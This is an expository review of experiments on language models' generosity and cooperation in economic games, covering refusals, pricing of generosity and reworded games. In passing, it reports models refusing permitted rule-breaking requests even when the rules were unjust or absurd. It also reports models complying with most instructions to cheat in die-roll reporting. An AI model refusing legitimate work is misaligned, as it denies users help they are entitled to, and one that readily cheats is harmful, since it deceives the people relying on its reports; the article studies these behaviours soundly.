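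In the textbook version of the task, with the study named in the prompt, the model refused 38 of 160 trials (23.8%) when it had no persona, 4 of 160 (2.5%) with the agreeable persona and 3 of 160 (1.9%) with the disagreeable one. The gap appeared in every version of the task and was smallest, at 10.0% against 3.8%, when the prompt named the study and the groups were invented and assigned by coin flip.

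Bose nearly missed the refusals because the software labelled them as formatting errors. It searched for set phrases typed with straight apostrophes, but the model wrote "can’t" with a curly one. Researchers usually drop formatting errors, and anyone who did so here would have seen an ordinary dataset with some noise.

This result comes from only one model and one task. The model divided points between groups and had no instruction to be selfish, so the refusals can't have been objections to selfishness. Perhaps they were objections to treating people differently by group. The reason the personas helped is also unclear. Any identity might have had the same effect, and Bose suggests testing this with a name and no personality. But if two one-sentence personas can remove most refusals, then the "no persona" and "selfish persona" samples in a dictator game may have very different patterns of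 missing responses.

### Why dropping refusals can reverse a result

In this invented example, a model plays a dictator game with and without a persona. Without the persona, it refuses in 24% of trials and gives an average of 40% in the rest. With the persona, it refuses in 2% and gives an average of 35% in the rest. If we drop the refusals, the persona appears to make the model less generous by 5 percentage points.

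The refused trials could have gone either way. If *r* is the share of refusals and *g* the average gift among the other trials, then the average over all trials must lie between two limits:

lowest = (1 − *r*) × *g*

highest = (1 − *r*) × *g* + *r* × 100

The lower limit holds if the model would have given nothing in every trial it refused, and the upper limit holds if it would have given everything.

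| Invented example | Refusals | Average gift in the rest | Lowest possible mean | Highest possible mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No persona | 24% | 40% | 30.4% | 54.4% |
| Persona | 2% | 35% | 34.3% | 36.3% |

The persona may therefore have lowered giving by as much as 20.1 points or raised it by as much as 5.9. Which it did can't be determined from the data, because it depends on what the model would have given in the 24% of trials it refused. The persona made the model more generous if it would have given less than about 16% in those trials, and less generous if it would have given more than about 25%. Asking again until there are 100 valid replies doesn't help, because it replaces the refusals with more replies from cases where the model didn't refuse, which hides the missing data.

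Bose's figures have the same weakness. In one condition, gpt-oss-120B had no persona and received the textbook version with the study named. In the trials it completed, its own group came out ahead by a fifth to a quarter of the points. Allowing for the refusals, the true figure could be anything from a 7% advantage for the other group to a 43% advantage for its own. Bose therefore treats the refusals as the main finding and the favouritism score as secondary.

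Some recent studies outside economic games handle missing replies properly. In *Following the Preference, Missing the Optimum*, a 2026 study of housing recommendations, one OpenAI model gave unreadable answers to 4.74% of requests with no identity cue and 2.37% of requests with one of the names. The researchers filled every gap first with the value that would most increase the difference, then with the value that would most reduce it. Because there were so few gaps, the limits were fairly tight. The share of recommended flats that were worse in every respect than another on the list was 39.0%, and it would have been between 37.8% and 41.0% whatever the missing answers were.

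Gaps can be much larger for particular models. In *AMEL* (2026), which tests how earlier messages sway models' judgments, 7.09% of replies were unreadable overall, but the figure was 22.3% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 28.4% for a Qwen model. A ranking of models by generosity would be unreliable with gaps this large. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, reports its refusals and repeats the analysis with each refusal replaced by the most common answer to that question. This is a weaker check than the worst-case limits, because it assumes the model would have answered the refused questions much like the others.

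All these methods assume that a refusal hides a choice the model would otherwise have made, but there may be no such choice. The safest practice is to report the refusal rate beside the average gift and treat both as results. Bose notes that researchers have found preferences hidden behind refusals, so a high refusal rate doesn't show that a model is indifferent.

### Is refusing to be selfish a prosocial choice?

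Among people it often is. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, had people write instructions for agents who reported die rolls, where higher reports earned more money. Many human agents who received an order to cheat fully reported honestly instead, although they would have earned more by obeying. It would be strange to discard such refusals as missing data about those people's values. The reasons that models state also sound moral. When Li and colleagues sent 200 harmful requests to each of 16 models, 70% of the refusals cited ethics and only 6% cited policy. (The requests were for things like help with violent crime, so these rates say little about games.)

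But a model can cite ethics without weighing anyone's interests. *Blind Refusal* (Pattison, Manuali and Lazar, 2026) tested 18 model configurations with requests for help breaking rules. When the rule was unjust, absurd, illegitimate or open to a justified exception, the models still declined 75.4% of the time. They declined 59.6% of the time even when helping required no dangerous knowledge. In more than half of the refusals, the model discussed why the rule might not deserve obedience, though the model that graded the replies overcounted such discussion. The models showed some moral sensitivity, since they helped with only 4.2% of requests to break fair rules, compared with 24.6% for the others. But they seem to have reacted mostly to the rule-breaking itself.

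The models in Köbis and colleagues' study, by contrast, were too compliant. Llama 3.3 carried out 79% of the requests for full cheating, and GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet carried out 98%. These models are old, but they had been through safety training, which did not give them a general aversion to dishonest gain.

A refusal can be principled without expressing a prosocial preference. A model that won't divide the $100 leaves the stranger with nothing, unless the experimenter has said what happens to the money after a refusal. Such a refusal looks more like obeying a rule against certain acts than caring about the stranger's income. Experiments can distinguish between these two explanations.

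One way to tell concern for the stranger from dislike of the selfish role is to let the model opt out without penalty. The prompt could say that if the model leaves, another player will divide the money. A model that gives $40 only because it dislikes the selfish role should leave, while one that cares about the stranger has a reason to stay and share, since its replacement might keep everything.

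The exit needs careful design. Ensign, Sleight and Fish (2025), in *The LLM Has Left The Chat*, gave models three ways to end a conversation: a tool to call, a set phrase to write, or a separate question about whether they wanted to leave. In continuations of real chats, models left between 0.28% and 32% of the time, depending on the model and the method. Answers to the separate question depended on the order of its options, and the researchers estimated its rate of false exits at 22%. Models left without refusing in up to 13% of the continued conversations. They sometimes left just because the user asked for role-play. A game with a selfish role and an exit therefore needs a matching game with a harmless role, such as the player obsessed with the number seven, to show how many exits come from role-play alone.

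Another test still tells the model that it is selfish but involves no other person. The model chooses between $100 for itself and $60 for itself. If it takes the $60, the word "selfish" is making it give up money for no one's benefit. If it takes the $100 here but gives up $40 when a stranger would receive it, the stranger's gain evidently affects its choice.

In the reverse test, the researcher asks the model for something generous that looks like misconduct. The model might play a character who breaks a pointless rule of the game to send the stranger an extra $50, at no cost to anyone. A model that weighs the stranger's payoff should be willing, while one that avoids anything resembling bad behaviour should refuse about as often as it refuses to be selfish. The rule has to be pointless and the $50 must not come from a third player, because a prosocial model would have good reason to refuse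 to take money from one stranger to give to another.

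## Experiments that change what generosity costs

If a model gives $40 because it values the stranger's money, the gift should depend on how much the stranger receives for each dollar given. Giving is cheap when each dollar brings the stranger $3 and expensive when it brings 33 cents. A memorised answer such as "give half" should not change with this exchange rate. Partial compliance should not change either, since a model that gives $40 only because it dislikes playing a selfish character should dislike it equally at any rate. A few choices at different prices are therefore more informative than hundreds of repetitions at one price. Many experiments on language models have instead varied the size of the sum, which is a much weaker test.

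### How people respond to the price of giving

Andreoni and Miller (2002), in *Giving According to GARP*, ran the classic version with 176 economics students. Each student divided tokens between themselves and a stranger in eight or eleven dictator games. A token was worth 1 to 4 points, often more to one person than to the other, so giving the stranger one point cost the student between a quarter of a point and 4 points. The experimenters paid out one randomly chosen decision at 10 cents a point. On average, students gave away 20% of their tokens when giving a point cost them 3 points, 23% when it cost one point and 32% when it cost a third of a point.

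Averages can hide people who choose erratically, so Andreoni and Miller also checked each student's choices for contradictions. Suppose a student has 40 tokens, each worth 3 points if kept and 1 if passed to a stranger. She passes 36, so she gets 12 points and the stranger gets 36. In another game, tokens are worth 1 point if kept and 3 if passed, and she passes only 4, so she gets 36 points and the stranger gets 12. In each game she could have had the other game's result with 16 tokens left over, so each choice implies that she prefers its result to the other. If she values extra points for either person, no stable preference can produce both choices.

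The general rule, which also covers longer chains of choices, is the generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP). Eighteen students broke it or a stricter version of it, mostly in ways that a tiny change in one choice would fix. Economists measure how serious such violations are with an index that is 1 for consistent choices and falls as the contradictions become more costly, and only three students scored below 0.95. The test was reasonably demanding, since 78% of simulated students who chose at random contradicted themselves over eight games and 95% did over eleven.

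The students were consistent in different ways. About 23% always kept everything, 14% always made the two payoffs equal, and 6% gave the tokens to whoever would get more points from them. The rest fell in between.

A language model that always passes on half of its tokens never violates the generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP), because a standard utility function produces the same behaviour. The researcher therefore also has to check whether the share of tokens passed on changes with the price of giving.

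### A player who dislikes being ahead

Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition and Cooperation*, proposed the model of fairness that researchers most often fit to these choices. For two players, it is

U = x − α × max(y − x, 0) − β × max(x − y, 0)

where x is the player's own money and y is the other player's. The number α measures how much the player dislikes being behind, and β how much it dislikes being ahead. Fehr and Schmidt assume that β is at least 0 and below 1, because a player with β = 1 would be willing to throw away a dollar just to reduce its lead.

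Now take a dictator with $100, and let each dollar given up bring the recipient *m* dollars. While the dictator is ahead, giving a dollar costs it $1 but narrows the gap by 1 + *m* dollars, which is worth β × (1 + *m*) to it. It therefore gives only if

β > 1 / (1 + *m*)

and it stops when the two amounts are equal, after a gift of 100 / (1 + *m*) dollars. Any more would cost money and put it behind.

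Suppose β is 0.6. At *m* = 3 the threshold is 0.25, so the dictator gives $25 and both players end with $75. At *m* = 1 the threshold is 0.5, and it gives $50. At *m* = 1/3 the threshold is 0.75, so it gives nothing. Keeping everything is worth 100 − 0.6 × 100 = 40 to it, while equalising would leave both players with $25, which is worth only 25. (This is the earlier condition *w* × *m* > 1, with *w* = β / (1 − β) = 1.5 for as long as the dictator is ahead.)

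| Type of dictator | Gift at *m* = 3 | Gift at *m* = 1 | Gift at *m* = 1/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dislikes being ahead (β = 0.6) | $25 | $50 | $0 |
| Always equalises | $25 | $50 | $75 |
| Maximises the total | $100 | Any amount | $0 |
| Selfish | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Follows a "give half" script | $50 | $50 | $50 |

The gift in dollars is a poor measure of generosity here, because the player with β = 0.6 gives less at *m* = 3 than at *m* = 1. The column where giving is expensive is the most informative, because it separates this player from both the script and a dictator who always equalises. Always equalising could reflect either a script ("make it fair") or a preference with β above 0.75. A higher price of giving would help to tell these apart. At *m* = 1/9, the dictator has to give away $90 for both players to end with $10, which only a β above 0.9 would justify.

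At *m* = 1, the model predicts a gift of $0 or $50, so it doesn't explain a gift of $40. Fehr and Schmidt concede that some people in dictator games seem to have an aversion to inequality that grows with the gap, which would allow gifts between $0 and $50.

### Language models at different prices

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023) ran a close copy of the Andreoni and Miller experiment on GPT-3.5 in *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*. The model divided 100 points between itself and a randomly matched person at 25 pairs of exchange rates, and the researchers repeated the series 100 times. The model's consistency score averaged 0.997, compared with 0.967 for people doing the same task.

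They also report that the model bought more for whichever player was cheaper to pay, with a correlation of −0.95 between relative prices and relative amounts. This is weak evidence of a preference, because a model that always split its points in half would have a correlation of −1, since half the points buy more of whatever is cheap. The utility function they fitted is better evidence. Its parameters imply that GPT-3.5 would give away about 75 of its 100 points at *m* = 3, 48 at *m* = 1 and 22 at *m* = 1/3, compared with about 27, 18 and 11 for people. So GPT-3.5 did seem to respond to the price in a way that raised the total payoff.

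The model's apparent preference depended on how the prices were written. When Chen and colleagues stated the same prices as how many points one unit would cost, instead of how many units one point would buy, its consistency score fell to 0.698. Simulated random choosers averaged 0.60 in a similar giving experiment described in *Experimental evidence of physician social preferences*. The price response also disappeared, and the correlation was now +0.27 when it should have been negative. The researchers suggest that GPT-3.5 falls back on an even split when the wording is unfamiliar. That can't fully explain the lower score, because an exact split of the points would have been perfectly consistent. The model probably misread some prices as well.

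A newer experiment, in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (Lu, Dhanda and colleagues, 2026), varied the cost of generosity, though this was mostly incidental. GPT-4o played 18 games that 112 people had played in an earlier study. Six were prisoner's dilemmas in which the second player sees the first player's move before choosing. As first mover, GPT-4o cooperated 97% of the time, against 30% for people. Its rate stayed between 94% and 100% across the six sets of payoffs, while the human rate ranged from 18% to 43%. Lu and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o hardly reacts to payoffs and may be applying a fixed rule, "cooperate when possible".

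The second player's choice is a cleaner test of generosity than the first player's. Once the first player has cooperated, the second either accepts equal payoffs or takes more at the first player's expense, and the game ends. This choice is a dictator game with two options, and the payoffs determine how much the second player gives up by being generous.

| Partner's gain per point given up (*m*) | β needed to cooperate | People who cooperated | GPT-4o |
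|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.56 | 15% | 90% |
| 1.3 | 0.44 | 20% | 100% |
| 2.2 | 0.31 | 31% | 98% |
| 3.0 | 0.25 | 29% | 100% |
| 4.3 | 0.19 | 40% | 100% |
| 11.0 | 0.08 | 50% | 98% |

People cooperated more as the cost of cooperating fell, while GPT-4o's cooperation rate barely changed. The cost was never high enough to show whether GPT-4o had a strong prosocial preference or was following a fixed rule. Lu and colleagues fitted a version of the Fehr-Schmidt model to all 18 games and estimated β at 0.61 for GPT-4o and 0.24 for people. Cooperation doesn't require a β above 0.56 in any of the six rows, so a player with β = 0.61 should cooperate in all of them.

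GPT-4o shows slight signs of responding to price. Its lowest rate in the table, 90%, is at the highest price. In the six trust games, it returned money 86% and 88% of the time in the two versions where *m* was 1, and 98% to 100% of the time in the other four, where returning was cheaper. With about 50 answers per version, each dip is small, but all three occurred where generosity cost the most. GPT-4o's cooperation also depended on what its partner did, since it cooperated only 2% of the time after a partner had defected.

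Two OpenAI reasoning models, o3-mini and o4-mini, almost never cooperated in the same prisoner's dilemmas. This result is easier to interpret because one of the games let the second mover give the partner 55 points by giving up 5, and a player who declines to do this has a β below about 0.08. Lu and colleagues treat their estimates as summaries of behaviour and don't claim that they describe what happens inside the models, which is sensible because many rules would fit the same choices.

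### Bigger pots

When an experimenter raises the sum from $10 to $10,000, each dollar given up still brings the other player one dollar. In the Fehr-Schmidt model, multiplying all payoffs by 1,000 multiplies the value of every option by 1,000, so the best share stays the same. A language model following the "give half" script would also give the same share, so an unchanged share can't distinguish a Fehr-Schmidt preference from the script. A changed share might come from a preference in which each extra dollar matters less, or from the way the language model processes large numbers.

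Cook and colleagues found that the size of the pot had almost no effect on the models' offers in their dictator games. They cite this as evidence of consistent preferences, but a model that answered "half" by rote would have produced the same result.

Araujo and Uhlig (2026), in *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, found less steady offers in the ultimatum game, where the responder can reject the offer. Six models proposed splits of sums from $10 to $10,000. Average offers ranged from 7.5% of the sum for GPT-5 mini to 67.9% for Llama 3.2, a small model from Meta. Each tenfold increase in the sum lowered Llama 3.2's offer by about 13 percentage points and the offers of three other models by 5 to 9 points. It raised the offer of Google's Gemma 3 by 6 points and had no clear effect on GPT-5 mini's.

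Average offers above half are the strangest result. Aversion to inequality can't explain them, since giving away more than half leaves the proposer behind, and a proposer normally doesn't need to offer more than half to avoid rejection. To prefer such an offer, a proposer would have to value the other player's dollar more than its own. Araujo and Uhlig suspect that training on human feedback has over-corrected some models towards politeness. But the generosity depended heavily on whom the model was playing for. With $10 at stake and another AI as responder, a larger Llama model offered about 92% when it played for itself and 20% when it advised a person. The stakes were the same, so a fixed weight on the other player's money can't explain the gap.

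The ultimatum game is more useful when researchers compare it with the dictator game, because the threat of rejection makes a stingy offer riskier. Polachek, Romano and Tonguc (2026), in *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games*, had ten models play both games with pots from 20 to 200,000 rupees. Selfish and altruistic players should both offer at least as much in the ultimatum game, because a rejection leaves both players with nothing. Five of the ten models did so consistently, but the other five, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, offered less when rejection was possible. It is hard to think of a preference over the two players' money that would produce this, so these models' generosity probably depends partly on how the task was worded.

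Polachek and colleagues took their design from an experiment in northeast India, where people offered smaller shares as the pot grew. Only Gemini 1.5 Pro steadily did the same. The other models matched people's behavior poorly, but that isn't evidence that they lack a preference, because a player with the simplest fairness preferences would offer the same share whatever the size of the pot.

### The same game in different units

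Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) tested this prediction of no change in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*. They multiplied every payoff in a repeated prisoner's dilemma by one of ten factors between 0.01 and 1,000. A player who cares only about the payoffs, whether selfishly or generously, should play the same way whatever the factor. Five models played 10,000 ten-round games against copies of themselves, in five languages.

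All five models changed their behaviour. Cooperation rates varied least for Claude Haiku 4.5 (37% to 45%) and most for Grok 4.20 (27% to 91%). The largest changes came at small payoffs, where the penalties in the game were often fractions such as 0.06. Han and colleagues suggest several possible causes, including the way models represent unusual numbers, but their experiment can't distinguish between them. Whatever the cause, a single cooperation rate for a model like Grok 4.20 partly reflects the units the experimenter chose.

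The units also changed the effect of persona prompts, which were either "You are cooperative" or "You are selfish" for each player. When no penalty was larger than 1, all five models cooperated more as the selfish character than as the cooperative one. At larger penalties, Claude and Gemini cooperated more as the cooperative character, while Qwen and Grok still cooperated more as the selfish one.

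The data don't explain this reversal, but the models may have misinterpreted the word "cooperative". The prompt described a criminal interrogation with options labelled A and B, so a cooperative suspect could be one who helps the police by betraying the partner. If so, some of the models played their roles well and the experimenters miscoded their moves. This is another reason to check which move the model identifies as selfish.

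### What the fitted numbers can and cannot tell

Researchers often report the α and β that best fit a language model's choices, but comparing these estimates with human values can be misleading. For example, Cook and colleagues fitted the Fehr-Schmidt model to dictator games played by nine freely downloadable language models and concluded that all but one, Llama 4 Maverick, were more averse to inequality than people usually are.

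Cook and colleagues use α for aversion to being ahead and β for aversion to being behind, the reverse of Fehr and Schmidt's usage, and report both as natural logarithms. The α of 0.423 for Mistral Small 3.1 therefore converts to a coefficient of about 1.53 for aversion to being ahead. Their human benchmarks, from a meta-analysis, are also logarithms (−0.86 for α and −0.71 for β) and convert to 0.42 and 0.49. Assuming the meta-analysis used Fehr and Schmidt's notation, the human figure to compare with 1.53 is 0.49 if Cook and colleagues kept its symbols, or 0.42 if they swapped them.

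The estimate of 1.53 is suspicious because Fehr and Schmidt ruled out values of 1 or more as implausible. The likely reason is that Cook and colleagues never varied the price of giving. Their model has three unknowns: aversion to being ahead, aversion to being behind, and the amount of random noise in the choices. A dictator game at one price shows only how sharply choices rise towards an even split and how sharply they fall beyond it, which isn't enough to determine all three. For Mistral Small 3.1, an aversion of 0.85 to being ahead predicts exactly the same choices as 1.53 if the noise and the aversion to being behind are also smaller. The safe conclusion is that its aversion to being ahead is above 0.5, which means that it tends to offer about half. A second price would have narrowed the range considerably.

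### Whose utility function is it?

Even a model that responded sensibly to every price might only be playing a generous character. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) gave three open models 24 personas with different priorities, such as caring only about their own money or equally about everyone's. The models then played three group dilemmas in which the returns, the starting inequality and the partner's strategy varied. The researchers fitted a utility function to each persona's choices, allowing for short-sighted planning, repeated moves and random lapses. The fitted priorities broadly matched the assigned ones, so a utility function fitted to a model's choices can describe a role assigned by a prompt.

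Consistency is also weak evidence of how a chooser reaches its decisions. *The nematode worm C. elegans chooses between bacterial foods* applies the same kind of test to a worm and notes that passing it doesn't establish reasoning. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) proposes training models to be consistent by penalising contradictory budget choices. A model trained this way could pass the GARP test whether it was selfish or generous.

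How much role-play weakens the evidence for a preference depends on where the role comes from. A generous character that a model adopts in every setting without being asked counts as a preference, because it is a stable pattern of choice, but one that comes from the prompt does not. Chen and colleagues told GPT-3.5 that it was "a human decision maker", so it may have been imitating how people give when it changed its giving in response to price.

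The best way to separate the two explanations is to change both the role and the price of giving. Suppose the prompt says "you are selfish" and the model gives away $40 when each dollar given brings the stranger $1 (*m* = 1). If the model still puts some weight on the stranger's money, it should give when each dollar brings the stranger $10 and stop when each dollar brings 10 cents. If it is only lowering a memorised $50 gift to satisfy the prompt, it should give about $40 at both prices. Abels and colleagues' design comes close to this test because it includes purely self-interested personas and varies the returns.

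They also found that preferences fitted in one dilemma helped to predict choices in the others, which a separate script for each game would not explain. But preferences measured with fifteen simpler choice tasks, including dictator-style divisions, did not consistently predict play in the dilemmas. A model's generosity in a dictator game, even measured at several prices of giving, may therefore be weak evidence of how it will act in a longer game when its own interests conflict with other people's.

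Price tests are worst at ruling out experimenter demand. A model that is predicting what a decent person would do could easily predict that decent people give more when a dollar does more good. Its choices would then change with the price as they would if it had a real preference.

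## The same game in different words

A model may split the money evenly in the dictator game because it recognises the game and recites a familiar answer, or because it gives weight to what the other player receives. Researchers can test this by retelling the game in unfamiliar words with the same payoffs. The model should then stay generous only if it has a real preference and understands the payoffs. In the best-known experiments of this kind, most models became less generous. Recitation is not the only possible explanation, because a new story can also change who receives the money and why, and an unfamiliar game is harder to understand.

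### Rewordings that leave the game recognisable

Einwiller and colleagues made the mildest changes, writing ten neutral versions of the dictator instruction and running each one ten times. They also tried eight system prompts, eight amounts and eight units, including litres of water and kilograms of rice, varying one of these at a time. Most models stayed close to an even split. Claude 3 Haiku barely moved, while Gemini 2.0 Flash and Grok 3 Mini were erratic. Gemini gave away far more when the unit was "BTC" than when it was "Bitcoin". Both names refer to the same currency, so a preference about money can't explain the difference.

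Short system prompts such as "You are a helpful assistant" made little difference to most models. The long system prompts from the DeepSeek and Grok chatbots made Gemini and GPT-4.1 mini clearly more generous, but the one from Claude did not. How much a model gives under a bare prompt may therefore be a poor guide to how much it gives inside a product.

Claude's steadiness doesn't rule out a memorised split, since all ten versions are still obviously dictator games.

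### A gift told as a discount

Cook and colleagues changed the whole story. In one version, the user has come back from Japan with yen worth, say, $100 at an exchange counter. An acquaintance wants the yen, and the user can offer a discount. At a 45% discount, the acquaintance pays $55, so the user gives up $45 and the acquaintance gains it, as with a $45 gift in the dictator game. If the acquaintance declines, the user gets the full $100 at the counter. In another version, a currency trader can offer a discount to an institutional buyer. In two more, a landlord can cut a tenant's rent.

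In the currency stories, offers from both Llama 4 models fell to zero. The other models' results depended on the story. The table shows estimated offers for small sums when the model gave no rationale.

| Model | Undisguised game, as adviser | Yen for an acquaintance | Rent cut (two versions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 (AllenAI) | 53% | 39% | 22% and 6% |
| Phi-4 | 52% | 53% | 16% and 6% |
| Phi-4 Reasoning | 30% | 16% | 23% and 23% |
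| Phi-4 Reasoning Plus | 35% | 13% | 26% and 28% |
| Gemma 3 | 0% | 0% | 13% and 12% |

Phi-4 was as generous in the yen story as in the undisguised game, but much less generous when the story involved rent. Gemma 3 gave nothing in the original game but gave something as a landlord. One of the rent stories asks how large a cut the tenant should expect, rather than asking the model to make a choice. A researcher who used only one of these stories could have concluded that disguising the game makes Phi-4 selfish, that it has no effect on Phi-4, or that it makes Gemma 3 more generous.

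Cook and colleagues think the disguises work partly by making models less likely to draw on what they have read about dictator and ultimatum games. In the undisguised game, the models often drew on that research in their written reasoning, which supports this explanation.

### What the adviser knows

Llama 4 Scout could identify the selfish offer in the undisguised game, since it recommended about 1% as an adviser but gave about 45% as a player. The role may not be the only reason for the difference, because the adviser's prompt also ends with a reminder that Player A's objective is to get as many points as possible, and neither player prompt does. Scout may have recommended 1% because of that explicit goal, and it might have kept the money as a player too if given the same one.

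The currency stories have a related problem, because they also make the model an adviser ("What should the trader choose for p?"). Scout recommended about 1% as an adviser in the undisguised game, so its zero in the currency stories may not be due to the disguise. OLMo 2's answers are better evidence that the disguise matters. As an adviser, it recommended 53% in the undisguised game despite the reminder about points, but no more than about 11% to the currency trader. It was an adviser in both cases and the trader's prompt included no goal, so the story itself must have lowered the offer.

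### Taking the prisoner's dilemma apart

In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026) changed the prisoner's dilemma in steps, whereas a complete retelling changes many things at once. They had four open models from 2024 each play 50 rounds against a copy of itself, and prompted each model to maximise its own total payoff and answer in one word.

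The first version included the game's name, the common payoffs of 3, 1, 5 and 0 points, and a hint that mutual defection is the Nash equilibrium, meaning neither player can gain by changing only their own choice. The researchers then removed the hint and the name, and changed every payoff *x* to 2*x* + 1. In the last version, they replaced "Cooperate" and "Defect" with "Circle" and "Square".

| Version | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-70B | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen2.5-72B |
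|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named game with hint | 2% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Hint removed | 3% | 100% | 100% | 91% |
| Name removed | 51% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Payoffs changed | 100% | 100% | 100% | 89% |
| "Circle" and "Square" | 72% | 52% | 36% | 47% |

The three larger models cooperated at least 89% of the time when the options were called "Cooperate" and "Defect", but 36% to 52% of the time with the new labels. The name of the game and the exact payoffs mattered much less, although Han and colleagues found that rescaling payoffs can strongly affect newer models. An analysis of the smallest model's internal activity also suggested that the words "Cooperate" and "Defect" influenced its choices.

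The smallest model did the opposite: it almost always defected in the named game and cooperated much more without the name. Its apparent selfishness seems to have come from recognising the game, so a memorised response can make a model look selfish as well as generous.

The larger models' perfect cooperation in the named game also broke down under two other conditions. When the models reasoned step by step before answering, Llama-3-70B defected in nearly every round, and the two Qwen models defected in most. All three also stopped cooperating when their partner was the smallest model, which kept defecting.

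The rates for "Circle" and "Square" also depend on how the software picks an answer. The figures in the table come from sampling, which sometimes picks less likely answers. When the researchers always took the most likely answer, Qwen2.5-72B cooperated in every round of the disguised game, and Qwen2.5-32B cooperated in 8% of rounds.

Lekeas and Stamatopoulos then generated 48 games with random payoffs, again naming the options "Circle" and "Square". Six were social dilemmas, with the same conflict as the prisoner's dilemma. In these, the three larger models cooperated between 0% and 39% of the time. In one game, cooperating lowered the first player's score by only 2 points and raised the other player's by 7, whatever the other player did, yet none of the four models cooperated in more than 8% of rounds.

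These rates appear to cover only the first player. The published distances from equilibrium imply that the second player often cooperated more than the first, with a rate of about 70% in one game between two copies of Llama-3-70B. The models were neither consistently cooperative nor consistently selfish in these games.

### Following the word or following the payoffs

A neater way to separate the effect of the words from the effect of the payoffs is to swap the payoffs behind the labels. Ong (2026), in *Impact of Task Phrasing on Presumptions in Large Language Models*, did this with GPT-4o and Mistral Nemo, two models from 2024. "Defect" was given the payoffs that normally belong to "cooperate", and vice versa. A model should change its answer after the swap if it follows the payoffs, but not if it follows the word.

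The table shows how often each model chose the option with the cooperative payoffs, whatever its label, in the first round of a repeated game. The models reasoned before answering, and each figure comes from about 20 runs.

| Wording | GPT-4o, usual payoffs | GPT-4o, swapped | Mistral Nemo, usual payoffs | Mistral Nemo, swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named game | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| No name, "cooperate" and "defect" | 100% | 35% | 90% | 15% |
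| No name, "X" and "Y" | 95% | 100% | 89% | 75% |

In the named game, both models always answered "cooperate", even when that had become the selfish move, which is very good evidence of recitation. An experimenter who counted words instead of payoffs would have recorded these selfish choices as perfect cooperation.

With the neutral labels "X" and "Y", however, both models followed the payoffs and still mostly chose the cooperative option. This may be strategy rather than generosity, since opening with cooperation can raise a player's total payoff in a repeated game. The result does show that a model can recite an answer when it recognises a game and reach a similar answer from the payoffs when it doesn't. GPT-4o may also have partly recognised the game despite the labels, since in one run it described "Y" as cooperation in its reasoning.

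Newer models also cooperate when no option is called "cooperate". Affonso labelled the options with pairs of letters such as J and F, and randomised both the letters and their order. The option names therefore can't explain Claude Opus 4.6's high cooperation rate or the large differences between models. The models could still have recognised the standard payoffs. Affonso also planned to test cover stories but did not run them at scale.

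Randomising the order of the options is essential. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models*, Gao and Raffo (2026) called the options "Blue" and "Yellow" and had five small open models play 100 rounds. Qwen2.5-7B chose Blue, which was always the cooperative option, every time. People in the same game cooperated 56% of the time with a fixed partner and 28.5% with changing partners. But Blue also always came first, so a model that always picks the first option would have produced the same 100%.

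### The disguise can remove the reason to give

The first objection to these experiments is that disguising the game may remove its moral content along with its familiar wording. A person who gives $40 to a stranger has no reason to offer an institutional currency buyer a 40% discount. The buyer isn't in need and expects a market price, and an employee who gave away the firm's money might lose their job. If a model gives to the stranger and not to the buyer, it may be using good judgement rather than revealing hidden selfishness.

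This objection is very strong against the currency trader story. Cook and colleagues chose stories to put more social distance between the two sides, and they note that social distance also lowers giving among people. Their experiment therefore changed two things that should each reduce the offer.

It is weaker against the yen story, which has a version with the user's best friend as the buyer. If models were responding to the relationship, the friend should have got a bigger discount than the acquaintance. The estimates differed by about two percentage points at most, and not always in the friend's favour. Perhaps the models treated both versions as requests for financial advice, so the buyer's identity made no difference.

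The objection also applies to labels. "Defect" suggests betrayal, and an invitation to "cooperate" suggests what the other player hopes for. People respond to such cues too. Lorè and Heydari (2023), in *Strategic Behavior of Large Language Models*, cite research in which people chose differently when the same game was presented as a Wall Street venture or a community one. A model that cooperates less when the words change is therefore not necessarily less sincere than a person who does the same.

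But even with the options labelled "Circle" and "Square", the prompt showed what the other player would receive, and a preference that gives weight to other people's payoffs shouldn't need the word "cooperate" to take effect. The instruction to maximise one's own payoff is a better reason to discount the low cooperation rates, because a model that ignored the other player was following that instruction.

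Stories can also make models more cooperative. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (Backmann, Guzman Piedrahita et al., 2025) compared neutral versions of the prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game with three moral stories. In the first, business partners have signed a contract to report their earnings truthfully. In the second, rival companies decide whether to violate users' privacy. In the third, they decide whether to use an environmentally harmful production process. The models had no stated goal and faced partners who either always cooperated or always defected.

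All nine models cooperated more in the moral stories. GPT-4o rose from 20% to 68%, Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 34% to 56%, and DeepSeek-R1 from 1% to 15%. In a check on two models, rewording the prompts changed the scores by only about two points on average, so ordinary sensitivity to phrasing doesn't explain increases this large.

These stories keep the moral content that the currency trade removes, but they also add other moral reasons to cooperate. A model may report its earnings truthfully because it signed a contract, or respect privacy because violating it is wrong, without caring what the other player earns. In the privacy and production stories, the main victims aren't players. Most models cooperated most in the contract story, where cheating hurts only the partner, but that story also has the clearest rule to obey.

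Lorè and Heydari combined four games with five stories and ran each combination 300 times per model. When the players were friends, GPT-4 always cooperated, even in the prisoner's dilemma, where it usually defected in the other stories. It mostly explained its choices by citing the long-term relationship, although the instructions ruled out any benefit from it. The friendship story in effect added a future payoff, so this cooperation could be self-interested.

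### Lost cooperation may be confusion

The second objection is that models may not understand the disguised game. In Lekeas and Stamatopoulos's experiment, the three larger models cooperated 36% to 52% of the time when the choices were labelled "Circle" and "Square". A player choosing at random would cooperate 50% of the time.

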